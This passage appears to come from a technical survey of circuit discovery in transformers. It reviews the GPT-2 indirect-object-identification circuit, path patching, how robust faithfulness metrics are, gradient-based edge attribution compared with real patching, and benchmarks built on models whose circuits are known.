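| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first and send a similar signal |
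| S-inhibition | 4 | At the last word, read these signals and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" but lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers stop working |

Wang and colleagues suspected that the S-inhibition heads pass on both which name to avoid and where it first appeared. To test this part of the account, they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. When only the position was reversed, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now favoured John. When the position was right but the name was random, it fell only to 2.45. With both reversed, it was −3.16, close to the normal value with the opposite sign.

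The formula 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name gives the logit difference for all six combinations tested, with an average error of 7% of its normal value. Each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and the name variable is 0 for a random name. The two coefficients were fitted to these same six results, so the formula summarizes them rather than predicting new ones. The reversal is still good evidence about the mechanism, because it comes from changing an intermediate signal inside the full model, which a test of the isolated circuit never does.

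### How path patching found them

To find the heads, Wang and colleagues needed to separate a head's direct effect on some later part of the model from its effects through other heads. They used path patching with pairs of prompts, an ordinary IOI prompt and one with three unrelated names. For a sending head and a receiver, such as the query input of a later head, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
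2. Run the IOI prompt again with every head fixed at its saved value, except the sender, which gets its value from the three-name prompt. Let the MLPs recompute.
3. Record the input that the receiver would get in this run.
4. Run the IOI prompt one last time, give the receiver the recorded input, let everything after it run normally, and measure the change in logit difference.

Freezing the other heads in the second step blocks every path through them. The MLPs in between still respond to the change, so they count as part of the direct path.

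Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. With the logits as the receiver, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head) reduced the logit difference a lot. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 increased it, and these two heads were called negative name movers. The first three heads gave the right name 59% of their attention on average. To check that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues computed what each head's weights would output for a given name. The name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

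They then used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found the S-inhibition heads. They found the duplicate token and induction heads by using the S-inhibition heads' values as the receiver, and the previous token heads by using the induction heads' keys.

### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. To see whether they had missed any name movers, they knocked out all three they had identified, but the logit difference dropped by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching with those heads knocked out, they found that other heads had begun to do the copying. The negative heads changed too, and head 10.7 now helped the right answer a little.

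Wang and colleagues picked eight backup heads that had an effect above 2% and were not already in another class. They describe this choice as arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Two others attend equally to both names, and one attends more to the first "John". The researchers suspect that the backups exist because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy, but they did not test this.

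*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes a toy model in which nodes A and B1 normally produce the output, while B1 suppresses a backup node, B2. If B1 is removed, B2 replaces it. The circuit containing only A and B1 reproduces the model's output perfectly but fails the completeness test, because removing B1 ruins the circuit's output and not the full model's. According to the paper, one can argue either way about whether a good circuit must contain B2. The answer seems to depend on the purpose of the explanation. B2 is needed to predict what happens when someone removes B1, but not to explain how the model produced an ordinary output.

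### The original scores

Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the 26-head circuit but left all the MLPs in place. The circuit's average logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it recovered 87%. The MLPs contributed to this result, since the full model's logit difference fell to −1.1 when they knocked out every MLP after the first.

On minimality, "Interpretability in the Wild" found that removing any head in the circuit changes the logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's value, provided a set of other heads chosen for that head is removed first. This is a very low bar. For the weakest backup heads, the logit difference changes only from 0.45 to 0.41.

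The completeness results were worse. Removing random sets of heads, or a whole class of heads, affected the circuit and the model about equally. But Wang and colleagues also searched for sets that would make the two differ. They built each set one head at a time, choosing from a small random sample the head whose removal changed the circuit's score most. With some of these sets removed, the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, nearly the entire logit difference. The sets mixed heads from several classes. Wang and colleagues couldn't say what the sets had in common, and they accept that the circuit fails this test.

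"Interpretability in the Wild" also tests a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few less clear-cut ones. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's. By faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit is the better explanation, even though it omits heads that clearly affect the output. Removing heads at random or class by class showed that it was less complete than the full circuit, but the targeted search found equally large failures in both circuits.

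The minimality test can't settle this either, because it is applied to one head at a time. Another of Niels and Iván's toy models has one node that does the task and two more that always output +1 and −1. Removing either of these two breaks the result, so each counts as necessary, but removing both changes nothing. Something similar may be happening in the real circuit, where half the heads can be removed and the average output moves closer to the full model's.

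Wang and colleagues made a more useful check by predicting when the full model would fail. If GPT-2 relies on detecting the repeated name, then repeating Mary as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, the model ranked John above Mary 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated John instead. They concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit, but the prediction was correct and concerned the intact model, so testing it required no ablation.

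### Rescoring the same circuit

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined how much the 87% figure depends on Wang and colleagues' method of measurement by keeping the circuit fixed and varying the test. They list six choices that every such experiment involves: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes or edges, what values to insert, at which token positions, whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it, and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else. The seven earlier studies they reviewed each used a different combination.

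Their score is the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. These were the effects of changing one thing at a time:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of heads | Rises, to nearly 150% on average |
| Insert values from single prompts instead of averages | Falls |
| Ablate at every token position instead of only the specified ones | Falls |
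| Average over more three-name prompts | Rises |
| Use prompts that mention the wrong name first | Higher than with the right name first |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Rises substantially |

The change from ablating heads to ablating edges is the most troubling. Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as heads joined by particular edges, but they tested it by ablating the heads outside it. This left every edge between included heads working, even those the explanation doesn't mention, such as the ones running directly from the previous token heads to the name movers. Miller and colleagues cut those edges too, so their test best matches the written explanation. Their online summary, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, reports that the circuit then averaged nearly 150% of the full model's score.

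The score also depends on how many reference prompts go into each average. Miller and colleagues reproduced the 87% with only about four prompts per average, and the score kept rising as they added more. They think the original code may have mistakenly divided the requested number of prompts among the 15 sentence templates. An average over a few prompts still contains traces of particular names, which may push the model towards wrong answers, and averaging over more prompts reduces these traces. If that's right, some of the missing 13% came from noise in the ablation rather than from the choice of heads in the circuit.

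Miller and colleagues found similar instability in two other published circuits. One identifies which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model reduces its accuracy to chance, 33%. Inserting activations from a prompt about another athlete reduces it to 0%, because the other athlete always plays a different sport. Resampling therefore supplies evidence for a wrong answer as well as removing information. The sports circuit also fell to 0% under resampling. They point out that the circuit's discoverers only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the result doesn't refute them.

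### What an average can hide

Even with the method fixed, the IOI scores varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. A small invented example shows how an average can hide this variation.

| | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 6 | 150% |
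| Prompt 2 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 100% |

The circuit is off by half on both prompts, but its average score is perfect. The average can therefore mislead researchers when they search for circuits as well as when they evaluate them. If they choose the subgraph whose average is closest to 100%, they may choose one whose errors happen to cancel.

The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 7 and 1, and the circuit's are 5 and 3. Both pairs average 4, so dividing the averages gives 100%. Scoring each prompt separately gives 71% and 300%, which average 186%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Miller and colleagues consider it more natural to average the percentages, but prompts with tiny denominators can then dominate the result. Such prompts almost certainly account for the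 scores in the tens of thousands. Neither average is much use without the spread. In the first example, the average distance from 100% would be 50 points, which gives a much better idea of how the circuit performs.

### Prompts on which the circuit fails

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looks directly for the failures that an average can hide, in the IOI circuit and two others. The greater-than circuit completes sentences like "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The docstring circuit, in a small four-layer model, predicts which parameter a Python function's documentation will describe next.

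Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso took 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts for each task and paired every clean prompt with every corrupted one, which gave a million pairs. For each pair, they ran the circuit on the clean prompt, filled in all other edges with activations from the corrupted one, and measured the KL divergence from the full model's output. They also tried matched pairs, as earlier tests had done. For IOI, matched prompts have the same place and object and differ only in the names.

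| Circuit | Pairs | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | freely mixed | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | freely mixed | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | freely mixed | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The worst IOI prompt in the mixed set was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model predicts "Tiffany" and the circuit predicts "them". The inserted values came from a prompt in which Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives a drink, where "them" is a sensible continuation, so the circuit seems to have produced the answer to that prompt instead. The docstring circuit has the same weakness. Seven of its ten worst cases share one corrupted prompt with a parameter called "file", and the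 circuit often predicts "file" although the clean prompt contains no such parameter.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend mixing prompts freely on the grounds that Wang and colleagues' explanation makes no reference to places or objects, so changing them outside the circuit shouldn't matter. I think that's a fair test of the explanation as written, and the circuit also plainly fails on some matched pairs. In one of them, Steven gives a kiss and the right answer is "Alicia". The model gets this right, but the circuit answers "Steven", with a logit more than five points above any alternative. The corrupted prompt contained neither name, so the wrong answer can't have come from there.

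The circuit did especially badly on prompts with a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. The evidence is thin, because the data contain only eight objects and four of the ten worst mixed pairs involve a basketball.

The greater-than circuit did much better. In all ten of its worst mixed cases, its top answer matched the model's. Its largest divergences are also easy to explain, because only a few two-digit endings are possible after 1694, while the corrupted prompts end in 01 and allow nearly all of them.

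Researchers can infer little about other prompts from the maximum in a sample, but percentiles are easier to bound. To bound the 99th percentile, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso use a slightly higher percentile of the sample as a safety margin. They prove that with the sample's 99.5th percentile, 1,049 independent prompts are enough for the bound to hold with 95% probability. Since so few prompts are needed, researchers have little reason to report only the mean.

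### Patching the rest of the model or removing it

All these tests leave the rest of the model running on substitute values. A stricter test sets everything outside the circuit to zero. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, apply it to IOI circuits that two automated methods, ACDC and EAP, found in GPT-2 small. ACDC works backwards from the output and drops each edge whose patching has little effect. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching. Under the stricter test, ACDC's circuit chose the right name 51.6% of the time and EAP's 58.3%, where guessing would give 50%.

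Some small subgraphs pass this test. Yu and colleagues' own method, DiscoGP, learns which edges and individual weights to keep and sets everything else to zero. They call the result a sheaf. For IOI, the sheaf kept about 2% of the edges and 2% of the weights and was 100% accurate. A version that removes only edges kept 3% of them and was also 100% accurate.

Yu and colleagues object that patching removes too little, which would make a circuit look better than it is. As evidence, they compared the signal on each edge before and after ablation. For IOI, the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was 0.943 with mean ablation and 0.996 with values from a similar prompt. For an unrelated sentence it was 0.597. Their objection may be right, but the similarity doesn't prove it. Most of what two IOI prompts share is grammar and general context, and the small remaining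 difference could contain all the information about which name is right.

The comparison also calls for caution because DiscoGP selects its edges with the rest of the model set to zero, the same condition used in this test, whereas ACDC and EAP were built for patching. Yu and colleagues also report 51.6% for ACDC when the other edges are set to their average values, which would mean that this circuit failed even on an easier test. But two other numbers in that row are identical to ACDC's results on a grammar task, so the row may contain a copying error.

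Yu and colleagues also did not run this test on the 26 heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. In the 2024 version of their paper, they treat that circuit as equivalent to ACDC's and call both unfaithful, which goes further than their experiment supports. The intact model also does not necessarily use a sheaf that can perform the task alone. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that structurally different subgraphs can each pass such tests for the same task.

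### Different ablations, different questions

One could reply that the scores disagree because they answer different questions. In the discussion below Miller and colleagues' online summary, a commenter argues that any clear enough question has a correct ablation, such as zero ablation for finding out what it takes to produce the behaviour from scratch. Miller and colleagues agree, and say this is what they meant by writing that the ablation determines the task.

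For IOI, their example is the decision to output a name at all. Zero ablation removes whatever the rest of the model contributes to that decision, so a circuit has to include that contribution to pass the faithfulness test. Mean ablation over three-name prompts preserves the contribution, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. The commenter adds that a description of mean ablation must also specify the dataset, since averaging over ordinary web text would remove the expectation of a name too. The authors accept this correction.

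Miller and colleagues show the same thing in a tiny transformer whose weights they know exactly because a program compiled them. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries token positions to an attention head. These positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's signal with one from another prompt (resampling) changes nothing, and the edge appears unnecessary. It appears essential under zero ablation, which removes the position information. An earlier study had tested search methods that relied on resampling against a circuit defined by zero ablation, which lowered their scores. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges in the same way for both the searches and the reference circuit, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

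This reply seems right to me about zeros and averages, and it means a faithfulness score is close to meaningless unless the method is reported with it. Instead of "87% faithful", a report should say something like "with all MLPs intact and all other heads set to their averages over a few three-name prompts, the 26 heads recover 87% of the average logit difference".

It works less well for the choice between averages and resampled values. The commenter points out that both can be seen as approximations to one quantity that take little compute. Write f(x, y) for the output when the circuit has values x and the rest of the model has values y. Ideally one would average f(x, y) over many y. Mean ablation averages the y first and computes f once, and resampling computes f for a single y. Because f isn't linear, these three results can differ, and the disagreement between the two methods is then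 partly approximation error.

Some of the variation in scores doesn't reflect a difference in what researchers want to know. For example, nobody wants to know how the circuit performs when the averages contain exactly four prompts. And if a circuit is claimed to explain how the model handles two prompts, scoring 150% on one and 50% on the other is unacceptable under any choice of ablation.

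## Choosing edges by gradient: edge attribution patching against real interventions

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand, deciding at each step which part of the model to examine next. Automating the search requires a score for every edge, and the obvious score is the effect of patching that edge. However, measuring this effect takes a separate run of the model for each edge on every prompt. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, so 1,000 prompts would require over 32 million runs for one task in a very small model. Many researchers therefore estimate the effects from gradients, which takes only a few runs per prompt but assumes that the slope at one point predicts the effect of a real intervention.

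### Removing edges one at a time

ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, uses real interventions. It works backwards from the output and removes each edge that, when patched, changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. A removed edge keeps its corrupted value for the rest of the search. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) call this a greedy search in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. The computation it requires grows with the number of edges.

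The order in which ACDC tests edges matters because removed edges stay corrupted. In the opening section's example, either of two paths, A and B, is enough to produce the answer. If ACDC tests A first, it removes A because B preserves the output. When it then tests B, no other path is left and the output collapses, so it keeps B. The resulting circuit works but omits half of the mechanism.

Scoring each path separately in the intact model would be worse, because both would score zero. Hanna and colleagues caution that scoring edges independently may give a less accurate circuit than ACDC, even when the scores come from real patching.

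### Estimating every effect at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores edges independently too, but it estimates the effects instead of measuring them. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, derive it from a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve with its tangent. Write m(e) for the metric, such as the logit difference, as a function of the signal e on one edge. Then

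m(e_corrupted) − m(e_clean) ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∇m(e_clean)

The left side is the true effect of patching the edge. The right side is the dot product of the change in the signal and the gradient of the metric. If corruption changes a signal by (−1, 2) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.1), the score is −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3, a predicted fall of 0.3 in the logit difference.

This takes little compute because a component's input is a sum of earlier outputs. A small change to any term in the sum has the same effect as an equal change to the input, so one gradient per input works for every edge into that input. A single backward pass gives the gradients for every component, and two forward passes, one on each prompt, give the changes in the signals. EAP therefore needs three passes for each pair of prompts, however many edges there are.

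The metric can't be the KL divergence from the model's clean output, though. That divergence is zero on the clean run and never negative, so the clean run is a minimum, where the gradient is zero and EAP would score every edge zero. Syed and colleagues avoid the problem by using task-specific metrics. This is a restriction, since KL divergence works for any task. It is also a common measure of the finished circuit, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) argues for using it to score edges for that reason.

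### When the slope is zero but the effect is not

The same failure can affect a single edge under any metric. Suppose the metric depends on a signal z through

m(z) = min(z, 1),

so that it rises with z up to 1 and then stays level. Let z be 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0, a true effect of −1. But at z = 2 the curve is flat, so EAP computes (0 − 2) × 0 = 0 and the edge appears irrelevant. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also describes EAP as unreliable wherever the gradient at the clean activation is close to zero.

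Integrated gradients, which section 2 applied to input tokens, solve this by averaging the slope along the whole path from corrupted to clean. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is (0 − 2) × 0.5 = −1, which is correct. In practice, implementations approximate this average using the slopes at a few points. With five points, at z = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, two of the slopes are 1 and the rest are 0, so the average is 0.4 and the score is −0.8.

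Hanna and colleagues built EAP-IG on this idea. It blends the clean and corrupted input embeddings in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. It also makes KL divergence usable, because the blended inputs don't produce the same output as the clean input. Wu and colleagues still had numerical problems with KL.

EAP-IG differs from the example because it moves the input steadily from one prompt to the other, not the signal on each edge. Suppose z rises from 0 to 1 in the first tenth of the path and from 1 to 2 over the rest. The slope is 1 for only a tenth of the path, so EAP-IG gives (0 − 2) × 0.1 = −0.2. Wu and colleagues correct this by multiplying each gradient by how far the signal moved in that step. Here the sum is 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1, which is the right size. They call the method CEAP, for conductance-based EAP, and prove that it ranks separate branches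 in the same order as patching when the branches simply add up. EAP-IG does not guarantee this. The proof doesn't cover branches that interact.

Gradients can overestimate effects as well as miss them. Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with real patching on the docstring task, in a model small enough to patch every edge. The match was weak (R² = 0.27), and EAP typically estimated about twice the real effect. For the outliers they examined, the metric changed quickly near the clean value and then levelled off as the signal moved towards the corrupted value, so the initial slope overestimated the full effect.

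### From scores to a circuit

The simplest way to select a circuit is to keep the n edges with the largest absolute scores. Absolute scores matter because an edge that works against the right answer is still part of what the model does. But the strongest edges may not connect to one another. In this invented graph, the budget is three edges:

| Edge | Absolute score |
|---|---|
| Input → B | 6 |
| A → output | 5 |
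| Input → C | 3 |
| C → output | 2 |
| B → A | 1 |

The top three edges are input → B, A → output and input → C. None of them leaves B or C, and none enters A, so pruning these dead ends leaves an empty circuit.

Hanna and colleagues instead use a greedy procedure that starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge leading into a node already in the circuit. In the example, it adds A → output, then C → output, then input → C. A still has no incoming edge, so pruning removes it and leaves only the route input → C → output. This circuit works, but it omits the route through B and A, which contains the graph's two strongest edges joined by a weak one. Underestimating a single edge can therefore keep several others out of the circuit.

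### Gradient circuits against patched ones

Hanna and colleagues used scores from EAP, EAP-IG and real patching to build circuits for six tasks in GPT-2 small. They tried sizes from 30 to 1,000 edges, or up to 2,000 where nothing smaller was faithful, and replaced the signal on every edge outside the circuit with its corrupted value. They aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance on the normalised score F.

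| Task | Example and expected answer | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | "…John gave a bottle of milk to": Mary | With logit difference, patching soon passes 0.8; EAP and EAP-IG level off at 0.6 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that": she | Patching leads up to 500 edges; both gradient methods eventually pass 0.8 |
| Greater-than | "…from the year 1741 to the year 17": 42 or above | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
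| Capital–country | "Tirana, the capital of": Albania | EAP-IG leads EAP by at least 0.2 at all sizes |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet": are | EAP's circuits fail completely below 1,000 edges |
| Hypernymy | "diamonds, and other": gems | At 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL is fully faithful and EAP is halfway there |

EAP-IG matched or beat EAP throughout, with about five times the computation. It also did so in two larger models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, where real patching required too much computation to include. On subject–verb agreement, EAP failed partly because its circuit lacked an edge between the input embeddings and the first MLP. Without that edge, many heads had no input, and pruning removed the entire circuit at 100 and 200 edges.

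The evidence is mixed on whether EAP-IG estimates patching effects more accurately than EAP, which would explain an advantage in faithfulness. Its scores had a higher linear correlation with the real effects (above 0.8 on every task), but its average error was hardly smaller than EAP's, and its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with the patching ranking. It had an advantage only among roughly the top 50 edges, which may be enough because most edges hardly matter. A much simpler method, which averages just the clean and corrupted gradients, did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement. This simpler method gives exactly −1 in the min(z, 1) example.

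The hypernymy result is odder, because the estimate produced a more faithful circuit than the real effects did. Hanna and colleagues suspect that EAP-IG may have left out important heads that lower performance, which would raise the score while making the explanation less complete.

### Why overlap with a known circuit is not enough

Syed and colleagues judged EAP by how well it recovered the circuits that people had already found for IOI, greater-than and docstrings. By this measure, EAP beat ACDC on two of the three tasks, despite its poor estimates of individual effects. They acknowledged that these circuits were imperfect and that the test can't be used for behaviours nobody has yet explained.

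Hanna and colleagues found a more serious problem when they tested the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found IOI circuit. Its faithfulness was 0%, while the corresponding circuit for greater-than reached 51%. The model's logit difference was nearly zero on their corrupted IOI prompts, so 0% faithfulness means that the circuit barely favored one name over the other.

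Overlap counts every node or edge equally, but a circuit with nearly all the right heads can still fail if it lacks the edge that feeds them. The IOI circuit found by hand includes only attention heads, so matching it doesn't show that the MLP connections are right.

Comparing circuits across tasks leads to the same difficulty. The circuits for hypernymy and capital–country had a node overlap of 0.58 (the nodes they shared, divided by all the nodes in either). The hypernymy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital–country task, but the capital–country circuit had only 0.2 on hypernymy. No symmetric measure of overlap could predict both results. Over all pairs of tasks, node overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86, but much of that comes from pairs of circuits that share almost everything or almost nothing.

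### Adding up scores over positions and prompts

An edge has a separate signal at each token position, and the usual methods add up its scores over all positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors this causes. If an edge scores 100 at one position and −100 at another, the total is zero and the method drops the edge. An edge with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

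They measured the first error for IOI in GPT-2 small by ranking the edges twice, once letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions and once using absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings. Repeating a single method on different subsets of the data produced a difference of only 3.9%, so sampling noise doesn't explain the larger difference.

Their version of EAP gives each edge a separate score at each position and adds edges for attention between positions. On the greater-than task, its circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary ones and were about as faithful. An ordinary circuit has to include an edge at every position or at none, so some of this reduction comes from describing the mechanism more precisely.

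Token positions are hard to compare across prompts of different lengths, because the fifth token may be a verb in one sentence and a name in another. Haklay and colleagues group tokens into labelled spans, so that "war" and "Black Plague" can both count as the subject. A language model can write these labels, but it needs information about the model under study. On the greater-than task, the language model first put all four digits of the starting year in one span. When the researchers told it which tokens had large gradients, it separated the last two digits, as the human labels did, and small circuits became more faithful.

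Averaging over prompts causes similar trouble. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a larger set and built a circuit from each. Depending on the task and model, CEAP's four circuits agreed with one another as much as EAP-IG's did or more, and their faithfulness was comparable. So better scoring can remove some of the instability without making the average circuit more faithful.

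Rewording is a bigger problem than resampling. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each subject–verb prompt in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. An average over all the templates mixes the two groups' circuits and may describe neither. In one case, the researchers patched a circuit from one prompt into another to encourage plural verbs, and the model favoured singular verbs instead.

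Results for a single prompt can also change sharply as the circuit grows. For one prompt, the distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.267 with 31 edges and rose to around 80 in larger circuits. A small denominator can inflate this distance, as Section 1 explained. Still, reporting only the best size for each prompt would give a very flattering picture, so Wu and colleagues also record the worst score at that size or any larger one.

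### A common benchmark

Methods are hard to compare across papers because papers use different tasks, metrics and circuit sizes. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a fixed set of prompts and their corrupted versions for four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Researchers submit circuits, or a ranking of components, for testing on prompts they have not seen.

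Each method has to supply circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it. Plotting faithfulness against size gives a curve, and MIB summarises it in two ways:

- CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve. Higher is better, so it rewards finding components that help the model get the right answer.
- CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and a level line at 1. Zero is best, so it penalises circuits that do better than the model as well as those that do worse.

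Errors in opposite directions can cancel in CPR, as they can in the averages in section 3, but they add up in CMD. CMD is therefore the more relevant number for explaining what a model does.

Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and methods that learn which edges to keep did best at locating circuits. In a later competition on the same benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions were both particularly effective (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). The success of filtering fits what Wu and colleagues found about resampling.

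*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) took first place by a wide margin with a ranking learned by training a score for each edge. Each training step picks a random circuit size k and uses the current scores to decide how much of each edge's clean signal to keep, with the amounts adding up to k. Corrupted signals make up the rest. The step then adjusts the scores so that the model continues to favor the right answer. Because k varies during training, the scores form a single ranking that supplies circuits of any size. The ranking is based on how edges perform together, so the method doesn't depend on estimating the effect of each edge alone.

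Its average CPR score on the MIB leaderboard was 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1, so these circuits' logit differences, measured from the corrupted baseline, averaged over five times the full model's. Their CMD must therefore be at least about 4.6, when the ideal is 0. The method is clearly very good at finding edges that promote the right answer, but this score is not evidence that its circuits behave like the model. Models whose circuits are known make it easier to judge whether faithfulness would be the right target even if circuits matched the model perfectly.

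Arora and colleagues themselves point out that very high scores at some circuit sizes can offset poor ones at others, and that large circuits dominate CPR because half of the range lies between 50% and 100% of the edges. Even a random ranking gets about 0.25. They propose another measure, compactness, which records how often the circuit favors the right answer and gives small circuits much more weight. Their method was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind on this measure, depending on what the nodes were.

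They also compared rankings of whole components. The weaker gradient methods ranked MLP blocks differently from the learned ranking, but not attention heads, while real patching broadly matched the learned ranking. This is consistent with EAP's failure on subject–verb agreement, where the missing edge led to an MLP.

### Using gradients to make a shortlist

Gradient scores take little compute but can be wrong, so a natural compromise is to use them to discard most of the graph and then check the rest more carefully. Syed and colleagues suggested running EAP first and then ACDC on what remained. On the docstring task, this recovered the known circuit better than EAP alone.

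Gu and colleagues combine EAP with edge pruning, which trains a mask over the edges to keep the output close to the original. They compared the three methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, each time removing about 94% of the edges:

| Method | Logit difference | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.13 | 4 seconds |
| Edge pruning | 3.48 | 2,921 seconds |
| EAP, then edge pruning | 3.42 | 1,579 seconds |

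EAP alone dropped some of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. The combined method kept them because it used EAP only for a lenient first round of pruning. Gu and colleagues say these heads scored low because they work together with other heads. That may be right, but they did not patch the same edges directly, so poor gradient estimates could also explain the low scores.

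Another option is to work out which estimates to distrust. For a change δ in a component's activation, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of the gradient estimate as

error = ½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder,

where H describes how the gradient itself changes as the activation moves. They found that this curvature comes mainly from the layers after the patched component. Across three model families it was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the component itself, with almost no correlation between the two. Correcting the estimate with the local curvature produced errors of more than 750%, worse than leaving it alone.

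The full term takes only one more backward pass. If the term is large compared with the original estimate, Zhang and Wang flag the component and apply the correction. Splitting the change into five steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B. They estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task for models of that size.

A single correction wouldn't help with min(z, 1), because the curve is flat and straight at z = 2, so the extra term is also zero. Several steps would reach the sloping part. Zhang and Wang report that their corrections improve the recovery of known heads for IOI and greater-than, but this measures overlap, so it has the weakness described above.

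The edges EAP selects may sometimes be too poor a starting point to use. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied how seven models choose the number of closing parentheses in a line of code. They report that methods such as EAP found no circuits with reasonable faithfulness in preliminary tests, but give no figures. Direct patching found circuits that scored at least 0.9 on every version of the task they tested. However, these circuits included all the MLP layers, and heads are counted separately at each position. For three parentheses, CodeLlama needed only 5 of these heads, while GPT-2 Large needed 6,748. A circuit that large may reproduce the model's output well, but it does little to narrow down how the model counts parentheses.

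## Models whose circuits are known: can the score pick the better circuit?

Nobody knows for certain which circuit GPT-2 small uses for the IOI task, so when two tests disagree about a proposed circuit, researchers can't check which test is right. They can avoid this problem by choosing a circuit first and then building a model that uses it. They can then see whether a search method finds that circuit, and whether a faithfulness score ranks it above the alternatives.

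### Building a model around a circuit

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler for this purpose. It takes a program written in RASP, a small language for describing transformer computations, and turns it into a transformer that carries out the same steps. The tiny transformer in section 3 that outputs the proportion of "x" characters came from this compiler.

Compiled transformers don't look much like trained ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most of their weights and activations are zero, and that no two concepts share a direction, although concepts often seem to in trained networks. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), compiled transformers also tend to be unusually wide and to have more layers than they need. A search method could do well on such models by exploiting these peculiarities.

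Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench by training 86 transformers to implement known circuits, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Each component of the known circuit has a counterpart in the new model. To train each new model, they run it and the known circuit on the same input, replace the values of a component and its counterpart with their values on a second input, and adjust the new model until the outputs match.

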